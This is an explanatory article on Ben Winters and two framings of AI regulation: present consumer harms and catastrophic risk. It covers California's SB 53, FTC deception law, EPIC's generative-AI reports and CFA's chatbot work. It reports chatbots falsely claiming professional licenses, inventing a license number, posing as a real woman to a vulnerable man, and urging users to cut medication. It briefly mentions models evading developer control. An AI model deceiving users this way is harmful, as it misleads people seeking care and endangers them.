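# Ben Winters on AI regulation: present consumer harms and catastrophic risk

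## Who Ben Winters is and what the two framings mean

Ben Winters is an American lawyer who directs work on artificial intelligence and data privacy at the Consumer Federation of America (CFA), a federation of US consumer groups. He argues that AI policy should start with enforceable rules against harms people already suffer, such as fraud, discrimination, loss of privacy and manipulation. Others want lawmakers to start with rare but enormous harms, such as an AI system helping a terrorist make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The two sides disagree to some extent about how likely such events are, but legislators still have to decide which rules to write into law and which to write first.

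Winters studied at SUNY Oneonta and the Benjamin N. Cardozo School of Law, and he came to AI through criminal justice. In 2019 he was an Equal Justice Works Fellow at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington that has worked on privacy and civil liberties since 1994. In a blog post from the fellowship, *Technology Adoption around the Criminal Justice System is a Tightrope*, he objected to software that scores defendants before trial. He argued that if the crime data is racially biased, the scores will be too, and that defendants may be denied bail because of their zip code or income. He led EPIC's AI and Human Rights Project and was promoted to Senior Counsel in January 2023 (EPIC, 2023). He then worked as an attorney advisor on algorithmic harm in the Civil Rights Division of the US Justice Department, according to *Ben Winters*, a staff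 biography from the Consumer Federation of America (CFA) that also lists his adjunct post at the University of the District of Columbia's law school. In *CFA State AI & Privacy Update # 1*, Winters (2025) calls the government job a "short stint", connected partly with the October 2023 executive order on AI, and says he joined CFA in October 2024. He has argued publicly about AI law in both advocacy jobs, from EPIC's 2023 reports to the People-First Chatbot Bill of his CFA years.

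The Consumer Federation of America (CFA) has nearly 250 nonprofit members, including advocacy groups, credit unions, electric co-ops, public power utilities and state and local consumer protection agencies. Consumer groups, labor unions and cooperatives planned the federation, and 56 charter members attended its first annual meeting in April 1968, according to its *Our History*. The members govern CFA through a board, and it lobbies for consumers before Congress, regulators, state legislatures and the courts. AI is one of many consumer issues it works on. In the last weeks of November 2026, it was also writing to officials about window coverings and the choice of state insurance commissioners.

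### Two starting points for a law

The *consumer-harm framing* is the view that AI rules should start from concrete harms people suffer now as buyers, users or subjects of automated decisions. The *catastrophic-risk framing* is the view that they should start from rare, very large harms, such as mass casualties or loss of control over AI systems. Neither phrase is a standard term, and the difference is easiest to see in the kind of statute each view would support.

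| | Consumer-harm framing | Catastrophic-risk framing |
|---|---|---|
| Which harm triggers the law | Injury to individuals, often modest for each and common | Mass death or very large losses from a rare event |
| Whom the law protects | The buyer, the user or the subject of a decision | The public, including people who never touched the product |
| Who must act | Any business that sells or uses the system | The few companies that build the most capable models |
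| When | Usually once a practice has hurt people or is likely to | Before release, and while the model is in use |
| Who enforces | Agencies, state attorneys general and often the injured person | A designated public office |

The rows describe tendencies, and the one on timing is the least exact. In January 2025 Winters listed his priorities for the year: restrictions on data brokers, privacy laws with data minimization (a company may collect only what it needs for the service the person asked for), disclosure of AI's environmental impacts, better law on non-consensual images and recordings, and transparency about automated systems. Several of these would apply to a company before anyone could show an injury.

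### A catastrophic-risk law: California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, writes the catastrophic-risk framing into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It was the first frontier AI safety law in the country, according to the law firm Goodwin's alert *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Frontier models are the most capable general AI models, and the act identifies them as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, is above $500 million.

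The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines catastrophic risk by a scale of harm and a kind of event, and both must be present. On scale, there must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's activity will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. In that incident the model must also do at least one of the following:

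- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

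*California's SB 53*, an explainer from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, misstates the definition's casualty threshold as "50 or more" and lists the weapons, crime and control conditions as if any one of them were enough to meet the definition. Under the statute, a model that evades its developer's control poses no catastrophic risk unless the incident could also pass the threshold for casualties or property damage. The same applies to fraud. The crimes in the definition include theft by false pretense, so a model that defrauded people unsupervised could in principle qualify. But the property threshold is more than $1 billion from a single incident, and ten thousand separate swindles of $500 each would total $5 million.

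The act mostly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Employees who work on these risks gain whistleblower protection. Only the state Attorney General can sue for civil penalties, which apply only to large developers and run up to $1 million per violation.

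Legislative staff called this a "very light-touch approach" in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) and noted that the bill set no particular standard for the disclosures to meet. Newsom had vetoed a stricter predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024. Amendments to SB 53, made to meet opposition, dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, even though the law is meant to act early.

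### A consumer law: unfair or deceptive practices

Unfair or deceptive practices law is much older and does not mention AI. Its federal version is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC, which enforces it, defines both terms in an overview of its powers (FTC, 2025). A practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

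A case begins with an investigation, normally out of public view, in which the FTC can demand documents, testimony and written answers. If the commissioners find "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, they can issue a complaint. The company may settle without admitting liability, in which case the FTC publishes the proposed order for 30 days of public comment. Or it may fight the charges before an administrative law judge, then appeal to the full Commission and after that to a federal court of appeals. A final order binds the company, and each violation can bring a civil penalty.

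The DoNotPay case shows how this works for a chatbot. The company sold subscriptions to a service advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer". In a complaint announced in September 2024, the FTC charged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the chatbot performed at the level of a human lawyer, and had not hired or retained attorneys to check its work. DoNotPay settled, and the final order, which the FTC (2025) approved 5–0, requires it to pay $193,000, notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop advertising that the service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. Because the case was about an unsupported advertising claim, the FTC did not have to measure the model's computing power or prove that anyone meant to deceive.

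The FTC has a harder time recovering money than that settlement suggests. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, that the agency could not use its injunction suits to recover money from first-time violators, as it had done for years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Unfair or Deceptive Acts or Practices (UDAP) Enforcement Authority* (2022), the FTC must now win a cease-and-desist order in its own proceedings before it can ask a court for monetary relief, unless the company has broken a specific rule, statute or earlier order.

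States also enforce consumer protection law. By 1971, 36 states had passed laws based on a model act that the FTC had helped write, according to *Strengthening State-Level Consumer Protections* (2025), a report by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Today every state and the District of Columbia authorizes its attorney general to bring these cases, as Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General* explains. Under the newer statutes, according to Open Casebook, the attorney general doesn't have to prove that the seller knowingly lied or that the victim relied on the lie, both of which an older common-law fraud claim required.

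Many of these laws also contain a private right of action, which lets the injured person sue. In Colorado, according to Justia's *Consumer Protection Laws*, a consumer can recover actual losses or $500, whichever is greater, and up to triple the losses if there is clear and convincing evidence of bad faith. But *Consumer Protection in the States*, a 2018 survey by the National Consumer Law Center, found significant gaps or weaknesses in almost every state's statute. According to the CFPB report, companies can also use forced arbitration clauses to keep consumers out of court, and some states make a plaintiff prove individual monetary loss.

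### One chatbot, two lawmakers

Suppose a large developer sells a chatbot built on a frontier model and advertises it as a source of vetted financial advice. A retiree follows its advice and loses $4,000 in a sham investment. A lawmaker who holds the consumer-harm framing asks what the advertisement promised, whether the company had tested the claim, and how the retiree can get the money back. The size of the training run doesn't matter to her, and she would be just as worried if the seller were a small firm reselling someone else's model.

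Her colleague, who holds the catastrophic-risk framing, asks whether the same chatbot could guide someone through releasing a pathogen. The people killed would not have subscribed to the chatbot or seen its advertisement, and a lawsuit afterward could only compensate their families. So he wants the developer to test for this ability before releasing the model, record the results and report problems quickly. He is content to leave small firms alone because they do not train models that large. SB 53 requires most of this but provides no power to stop a model's release.

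Neither law would help much with the other's case. The retiree's loss is 250,000 times too small to meet SB 53's property threshold. The FTC can ask a court to stop a company that is about to break the law, but it would first have to suspect that the model could help with a pathogen, and Section 5 doesn't expressly require developers to find out. The two laws overlap in their approach to deception. Like deception law, SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements, in this case by frontier developers about catastrophic risk from their models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

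The two lawmakers can agree on every fact and still differ over priority and method. He may think that existing law deals with fraud but not with pathogens, even if he accepts that chatbots help to cheat people every day. She can accept that a model might one day help to kill thousands and still put fraud first, because it already has victims and the courts know how to help them. A legislature could act on both concerns, and SB 53 expressly leaves duties and remedies under other laws in place. The distraction argument is that attention to existential risk draws political effort away from present harms. This is a further claim, about how politics works, and it needs its own evidence.

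### Are there really two camps?

Public debate often treats this difference as part of a larger dispute between "AI ethics" and "AI safety" or "alignment". In *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) regard the two camps as stereotypes. They open with the example of a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute asked AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Other researchers objected that the letter focused on speculative risks and ignored harms the industry was already causing. In the stereotype, the ethics camp cares about bias and inequality, sees the causes as social and dismisses talk of powerful AI as hype, while the alignment camp cares about human extinction, sees the problem as technical and believes the hype.

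One root difference, Bristow and colleagues suggest, is how likely each group considers AI systems that nobody can control. They add that the groups' values differ, with one wanting to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, and the other giving priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. But they also find wide agreement. Both groups doubt that technology companies take responsibility seriously, want strong regulation, and support many of the same proposals. Many people fit neither description, including security professionals, open-source developers and regulators. The usual labels are also misleading, since "near-term" problems such as discrimination will last for the foreseeable future and "long-term" ones may cause serious damage within a decade.

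The range of support for SB 53 partly supports this. The Assembly committee's analysis lists civil society organizations, labor, AI safety groups and the AI developer Anthropic among the bill's supporters. But Bristow and colleagues argue from the literature, with some references withheld because the subject is sensitive, and they did not survey anyone. They acknowledge that some critics reject any attempt to bridge the divide, though they believe these critics are a minority. Some on the ethics side would cooperate only if the other side admitted that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real.

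Winters does not fit this scheme well. His early work on bail algorithms clearly belongs with the ethics camp, but the stereotype says that camp focuses on harms that existing legal frameworks fail to capture. In January 2025, Winters called the enforcement of existing privacy and consumer protection laws "critical" and pointed to Texas's suit against the insurer Allstate over location data and California's settlements with unregistered data brokers. The stereotype also leaves out fraud, which consumer law has long addressed.

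## 2023 and 2024: the EPIC reports and the argument about distant harms

On May 23, 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, EPIC (2023) announced *Generating Harms*, a report on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request. Five days later Tech Policy Press released *Responsible Release and Accountability for Generative AI Systems*, in which Hendrix (2023) interviewed Winters and his colleague Calli Schroeder. Winters said that the hype had people "focusing on harms that are very abstract and in the future", although advocates had spent years documenting current harms from older kinds of AI. He and his colleagues wanted to show the same harms recurring in generative AI, and to name them precisely so that lawmakers would have something better to work from than vague proposals steered by corporations.

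Eight people contributed to *Generative AI’s Impact & Paths Forward* (Fergusson, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2023), and Winters was one of its four editors. But he signed the introduction, in which he called the rapid release of these systems without adequate safeguards "clear evidence that self-regulation has failed". He described existential risks as "speculative long-term risks" in which robots replace people and take over, as in *I, Robot*. He gave no argument that such events are unlikely. His description also omits misuse, such as a person using a chatbot to help make a biological weapon, which could happen without machines taking over.

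### Sorting harms by type

EPIC took its categories from two existing lists. Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove had divided privacy harms into physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms. Joy Buolamwini's list of algorithmic harms includes loss of opportunity, economic loss and social stigmatization, which includes increased surveillance and loss of liberty. Most chapters take one issue, such as scams or impersonation, explain the risk, sort the harms by type, give examples and propose remedies. Schroeder told Hendrix that common categories made it easier to compare, say, the harm of copying an artist's work with the harm of exposing someone's medical history.

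The privacy chapter, "Profits Over Privacy", begins with training data. Developers need huge amounts of text and images, and many scrape them, or copy them automatically, from public websites. Much of this material is personal. Someone who posts a work history on LinkedIn wants employers to see it there and has not agreed to its use in training a chatbot. Other people never chose to publish their information, because an acquaintance posted it or a software error exposed it.

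Scraping can make this information more dangerous. Facts that are harmless on separate websites may be revealing once a company puts them together. Schroeder gave the example of a person whose location data shows a visit near an abortion clinic and who has also searched for medical leave. The developer also keeps its copy after the person deletes or corrects the original. The chapter raises similar concerns about what users type into chatbots, since companies may keep those conversations and train on them.

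Fergusson and colleagues list six resulting harms, which Winters went through in the interview. The first is physical, since people such as stalking victims may be unable to remove information that puts them in danger. The second is economic. Businesses are harmed when their trade secrets enter a training set, and Winters thought individuals could lose money too. The third is psychological, the fear or frustration of knowing that one's data is exposed. The other three concern autonomy. People cannot keep their data out of the system, nobody tells them or asks them about its use, and they cannot correct mistakes. As an example of the last, Winters cited a law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely included in a list of academics accused of sexual misconduct, the kind of error that can make someone lose their job and reputation.

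The chapter's two examples support some of these categories better than others. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT while it investigated, and OpenAI then added privacy disclosures and controls. Photos from private medical records also turned up in LAION-5B, a public database that developers use to train image generators. Both examples show that people had lost control of their data, but neither shows a stalker finding a victim through an AI system. The authors say they cover "documented and anticipated harms". Some of the harms EPIC lists were thus forecasts, though of familiar kinds, which makes the contrast between present and speculative harm less sharp than Winters's introduction suggests. The categories also give a lawmaker no way to weigh a common, modest injury against a rare and enormous one.

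### What the 2024 sequel added

In May 2024, EPIC published a second report, *Generating Harms*, by Fergusson, Geoghegan and colleagues. Winters is not among its contributors or editors. Schroeder, who by then led the AI and Human Rights Project, signed the introduction. The report kept most of the earlier categories and added chapters on elections, privacy, data degradation and the licensing of content for AI training. It also reviewed how governments and private groups were responding.

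The elections chapter added a category missing from the two original lists, "societal" harm, which covers damage to public trust in voting and government. Its examples include robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice shortly before the New Hampshire primary and urged Democrats not to vote in it. A year earlier, EPIC had warned in its first report that generative AI would make election deception faster and more believable. Winters had also told Hendrix that information manipulation, including scams, was the use that worried him most.

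### Three recommendations and some older remedies

Hendrix asked both guests for their top three recommendations. Winters first recommended a federal law against deceiving or intimidating people about an election or a candidate. His examples were a message telling one party's supporters to vote on the wrong day and a fake celebrity endorsement in a cloned voice. He wanted the law to include a private right of action. The bill he had in mind, the Deceptive Practices and Voter Intimidation Prevention Act, predated the boom in generative AI.

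His second recommendation was data minimization, either through an FTC rule or through legislation such as the proposed American Data Privacy and Protection Act. His third was that developers should publish the environmental footprint of their models, including the energy and water used to train and run them. He asked for much less here, accepting informal disclosure through conferences and papers, although he had worried in his introduction that legislators might settle for "marginal disclosure and transparency requirements".

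None of the three depends on how capable a model is. A voter misled into going to the polls on the wrong day loses their vote whether a person or a chatbot wrote the message. Winters argued more generally that lawmakers could start to address generative AI with the solutions already needed for "the problems we've had for the last 10, 15 years." Fergusson and colleagues similarly want lawmakers and plaintiffs' attorneys to explore how product liability, the law that holds manufacturers and sellers responsible for injuries from defective products, could apply to generative AI.

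They also discuss Section 230, the federal provision that protects internet companies from many claims over information that other people provide. They argue that if a chatbot invents an accusation against someone, the company helped create the information and should not have this protection. The company may still have it if the chatbot only repeats a defamatory sentence that the user typed in. In cases between these two, courts would have to decide whether the company contributed materially to what made the content unlawful.

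Winters's claim covers laws against unfair or deceptive practices, which officials could already enforce, as well as the election bill and the federal privacy act, which were still proposals. The privacy chapter acknowledges that no US statute stopped companies from scraping personal information to train generative AI, and that American privacy laws mostly exempt public information because of concerns about free speech. It also calls data minimization "fundamentally at odds" with building large training sets from public information without disclosure or consent. This older idea therefore did apply to the new systems, but a strict version would have forbidden much of what companies did to build them. Winters did not explain in the interview how any of these remedies would deal with a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

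### Altman's licensing proposal

Winters also told Hendrix that there had been "a successful effort" to move the focus to harms that are "really far away", along with talk of new agencies and licensing schemes. He described these as the things Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was "trying to say in front of Congress". Altman had testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for specific reforms, Altman gave three, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023):

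- a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the license away;
- safety standards with tests that a model must pass before release, for example on whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers;
- audits by independent experts.

In his written testimony, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a crucial threshold of capabilities. He told the senators that computing power would be the easiest way to set the threshold, but he preferred to define it by what a model can do. His examples were a model that could help create new biological agents and one that could manipulate people's behavior or beliefs.

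Winters was right that this proposal was for the future. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach to artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across a wide range of tasks. But he also discussed harms closer to Winters's concerns. He wanted labels on AI-generated images, and when Senator Jon Ossoff asked about a national privacy law, he said it would be good to have one. He suggested that users should be able to opt out of having companies train on their data, then explained that he meant what people type into a system, not what is already on the public web. This opt-out would not cover the scraping at the center of EPIC's complaint. It would also require users to refuse, whereas data minimization would limit the company from the start.

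Christina Montgomery of IBM, the other company at the hearing, opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest for the riskiest. She did not want to "slow down regulation to address real risks right now", and pointed out that existing regulators claimed authority in their own fields. In this respect IBM was closer to Winters than to Altman. Senator Christopher Coons replied that those regulators lacked money and many of the legal powers they needed, which is also a problem for anyone who hopes to rely on older remedies.

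### The White House commitments

On July 21, 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House, which are public promises that no regulator has the job of enforcing. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called them "an important first step". The companies agreed to test models for dangers such as help with weapons, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) and reward outsiders who find flaws. They also promised to develop ways to identify AI-generated content, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, research bias and privacy, and apply AI to major social problems.

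The July commitments did include present harms, although for bias and privacy the companies mostly promised research. According to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market. They therefore did not help anyone already defamed by GPT-4's output.

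EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) noted that the White House had given no method for making the companies keep their commitments. In EPIC's statement (2023), deputy director Caitriona Fitzgerald welcomed the administration's use of its authority but said that voluntary commitments "are not enough when it comes to Big Tech". She asked Congress and federal regulators for "meaningful, enforceable guardrails". Winters did not sign the statement, and there is no known comment from him on these commitments, but his verdict on self-regulation two months earlier suggests that he would have agreed with her.

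Eight more companies signed the commitments in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang and colleagues later scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. These scores measure public evidence of compliance, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private. They also don't show whether the commitments changed what the companies did. The commitments remained in place after the government rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody had set up a way to monitor them.

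### Was attention diverted?

The distraction argument, as Winters put it to Hendrix, contains two claims: that public and political attention moved from present harms to distant ones, and that someone intended the shift, presumably because companies gain from it. Either could be true without the other. A sincere warning about extinction could draw attention away from a privacy bill, and a company could try to change the subject and fail.

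The claim about attention is most persuasive when applied to institutions. A legislature has limited hearing days, staff and outside experts. If it uses them on licensing future models, a bill on data collection may never reach a vote, even if every legislator still cares about privacy and the warnings about extinction are correct. In June 2023, a *Nature* editorial argued that talk of AI doomsday encouraged a race between nations and let a narrow group of technology executives dominate the debate about regulation. "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", the editors wrote, in a passage that *Big bang, low bar* quotes.

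Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned arguments of this kind into explicit premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies frame the debate around the future, and leads politicians to write bills about future AI. The second is that these four effects distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did grow, nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. They also deny that attention is fixed, since worry about one danger of AI may lead people to notice others. They accept that there are some trade-offs,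 because work such as cleaning biased training data may do little about extinction, but they judge the argument "largely unsupported".

Five kinds of evidence from 2023 point the same way, though none is strong by itself.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as larger dangers, but the UK's AI Safety Summit the next month concentrated on extreme risks. Swoboda and colleagues consider that natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits discuss warming rather than the loss of local habitats.

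Google searches for AI ethics, and for the people and organizations working on it, held steady or grew after existential risk became news that spring.

*Followers.* Several well-known critics of present harms gained Twitter followers faster than before.

Two large foundations, Ford and MacArthur, continued to fund groups such as the Algorithmic Justice League. On November 1, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms.

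A field can work on both an immediate harm and a larger, later one, as environmentalism did when rich countries reduced air pollution and also began to address climate change. The comparison with AI is imperfect because many critics of AI care only about the immediate harm, while few environmentalists do.

Public interest in AI rose in 2023, so searches and followers could have grown even if existential risk was taking attention that present harms would otherwise have had. Foundations plan their grants months ahead. The policy evidence shows that officials were still considering present harms, but not what they would have done if existential risk had never come up. In January 2025, Swoboda and colleagues cited Governor Newsom's veto of California's catastrophic-risk bill as a sign that politicians were not preoccupied with future AI. Eight months later he signed SB 53, which weakens that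 example but doesn't prove distraction, since he had also signed laws on deepfakes.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five headlines about existential risk from AI. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. All participants then rated different outcomes. In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised people's estimates of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and of its capacity to cause immediate harm by 0.18. In one result from the second experiment, however, readers of those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop narrowly missed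 statistical significance after correction for testing many hypotheses, and it did not appear in a larger third experiment. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence that frightening headlines don't make ordinary readers forget about bias or fraud, but much weaker evidence about what a Senate committee spends its time on. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that funding, expertise and regulatory attention remain open questions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

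A survey of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), offers some indirect evidence on specialists' concerns. Each expert chose the three areas that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, but only 26.8 percent chose them, followed by concentration of power (23.5 percent) and disinformation (22.1 percent). Three years after the *Nature* editorial, no single concern dominated the field, though the survey didn't cover how governments were spending their time.

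EPIC gave two different accounts in May 2024 of whether the debate was focused on present harms. Schroeder wrote in the second report that, despite industry efforts to change the subject, "the focus is now squarely on the present". If so, the diversion that Winters had called successful a year earlier had failed, at least by then. But in the press release for the same report, *Generative AI Potential Benefits are Overshadowed by Actual Harms* (2024), EPIC complained that discussions of harm often dealt with "hypothetical future harms that evoke science fiction".

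### Do companies gain?

A company that talks about distant danger might look responsible, make its product sound powerful, or help design rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, raised the last possibility in the other half of Hendrix's podcast, saying she feared an "undue regulatory burden on smaller actors" from licensing. Hugging Face had its own interest in the question. Altman had told the Senate that new rules should not hold back small companies, researchers or open-source developers, and a high threshold would exempt most of them at first.

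The linguist Emily Bender suggested to Tech Brew (2023) that Nvidia and IBM may have been absent from the White House commitments partly because they were less invested in the story of an AI takeover: "I don't see Nvidia and IBM playing that game so much". Both signed in September, which weakens her explanation. She also suggested that, with Congress divided, White House officials may have made the deal to look as if they were doing something. On that account, present harms went without new laws because Congress was stuck, regardless of what anyone said about extinction.

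Swoboda and colleagues doubt that companies would choose this strategy. Tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers of their products, and a company that frightens the public invites regulation. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, so the paper does not come from a neutral party. The argument also assumes that fear leads to binding rules. In the summer of 2023 it led to promises about future models, with nobody to enforce them, and Wang and colleagues warn that such promises can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. These promises plausibly benefit the companies and require little of them, but that does not show that the companies raised distant risks to get this benefit. In the interview, Winters offered no evidence of their motives beyond Altman's testimony.

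## October 2024 to July 2026: fraud, chatbots and enforceable rules

In 2023 Winters argued that lawmakers could start addressing generative AI with remedies they already had or had already drafted. He had the chance to try this at CFA, where between June 2025 and July 2026 he signed a complaint under existing state and federal law, co-wrote a model bill on chatbots, and gave a Senate committee a long list of measures against fraud.

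### The therapist complaint

Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio let people design chatbot characters for others to talk to. The designer supplies little more than a name, a description and a greeting, and the company's language model generates the rest. Character.AI offered more than sixty characters related to therapy. On June 10, 2025, the Consumer Federation of America (CFA) and 21 other organizations asked the FTC and the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of every state to investigate both companies. The complaint, *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), which Winters signed, describes tests of both services.

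The testers began with Character.AI's most popular mental health character, "Therapist", which had logged 46 million interactions. Its replies listed two counseling credentials, but when the testers asked for a license number, it refused, falsely claiming that professional ethics forbade giving one. A therapy character on Meta's service claimed to be licensed in Washington, New York and Maryland, then in 33 more jurisdictions. The testers also made their own "Trauma therapist" and wrote in its description that it was unlicensed. It still gave them a North Carolina license number, but the state's social work board had no license under that number.

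CFA gave four grounds for action. The characters falsely claimed to be licensed. They also promised confidentiality, although both companies reserve the right to use conversations for purposes such as marketing. The companies promoted characters that broke the companies' own terms of use. Their warnings were also inadequate. On Character.AI, a small notice that the therapist was not a real person disappeared after the first exchanges. The claims about licenses and confidentiality fit deception law well because each is a specific falsehood about something important to someone seeking treatment. The argument from the terms of use is weaker because the clauses CFA quotes are mostly rules for users, and a company can fail to enforce those without having promised anyone that it would.

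Both companies could argue that Section 230 protects them because a user created the character. CFA anticipated this defense, arguing that the designer has no direct control over what the model writes after the greeting. CFA's own therapist character is good evidence for this, because its only instruction about licenses was that it had none, and the model claimed to have one anyway. CFA also pointed out that ChatGPT made no such claims when CFA tested it, and that Character.AI already blocked some characters, including Superman.

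Two states have since acted on the same problem. In October 2025 California Governor Newsom signed AB 489, which prohibits AI systems from impersonating licensed medical professionals, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *California Enacts Suite of Innovative Tech Regulations* (2025). CFA had led 19 organizations in asking him to sign it. In May 2026 Pennsylvania's Department of State sued Character.AI over a chatbot that posed as a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake state license number. Winters said in CFA's *CFA Applauds Pennsylvania for Enforcing Their Unlawful Practice of Medicine Laws* that he hoped the suit would be "the first in a long line of actions". CFA mentioned its complaint in both announcements but did not claim to have caused either state's action.

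The behavior continued after the complaint. CFA and the US PIRG Education Fund tested five therapy characters on Character.AI for a January 2026 report. The characters at first discouraged the testers from abruptly stopping their medication, but Winters (2026) told the Senate in *The AI Deception Machine* that these safeguards wore down. The characters then encouraged a lower dose of antidepressants and urged the testers to disregard their doctor.

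### The People-First Chatbot Bill

A complaint depends on officials choosing to act and on existing laws covering new products. As an alternative, Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) offered legislators a model bill, the *People-First Chatbot Bill*, in January 2026. Kara Williams works for EPIC and Brendan Bouffard for Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. More than 70 organizations endorsed the bill. Unlike SB 53, it applies to anyone who creates, distributes or makes available a chatbot, so a shop that adds one to its website has the same duties as OpenAI.

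The privacy rules bar a provider from selling chat logs, using them to choose advertisements, or training models on what minors type. The provider needs an adult's explicit consent to train on their conversations and may not give worse service to someone who refuses. It may use other personal data to shape replies only if the user has asked for something that requires it and has consented.

A provider also may not imply that its chatbot's output is equivalent to the work of a licensed doctor, lawyer, accountant or financial planner. It must tell users that they are talking to a chatbot before the first reply, every hour after that, and whenever they ask. Winters's Senate testimony describes the case of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old who was cognitively impaired after a stroke. In March 2025 he set out to visit "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that had insisted it was a real woman and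 given him an address. He fell on the way and died. The bill would have forbidden the chatbot from claiming to be real, but a notice might not have stopped him, since he went even though his wife had pleaded with him not to.

The January text required monthly assessments for "risks of harm to users" and left the attorney general to describe them. In June 2026, Winters and colleagues specified that providers would assess the risk of death, suicide attempts, psychiatric emergencies, emotional dependence and compulsive use, and publish information about the results at least quarterly. For users under 18, providers would have to switch off any feature that creates an unreasonable risk of these harms.

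The liability section goes furthest. It declares that chatbots are products under product liability law, a question courts would otherwise have to decide case by case. It also makes a provider liable for any injury it causes a user through the chatbot, even if the provider took all reasonable care and never dealt with the user directly. The authors compare chatbots to a charger that starts a fire or an airbag that fails to deploy. But those products are defective, and the bill's liability section doesn't mention a defect, which the injured person has to prove in an ordinary product case.

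This section provides compensation only for users. If someone planned an attack with a chatbot's help, the victims' families would have to rely on the bill's general duty not to cause injury, or on ordinary product law.

Attorneys general, district attorneys and municipalities could sue over any violation, and only they could enforce the safety assessments. Individuals could sue over the privacy and disclosure rules and recover the greater of their actual losses or fixed damages, set at $5,000 for each privacy violation and $5,000 in total for disclosure failures. They wouldn't have to prove a financial loss, because a violation would count as an injury in itself. Courts could also award punitive damages and legal fees, and order violators to stop.

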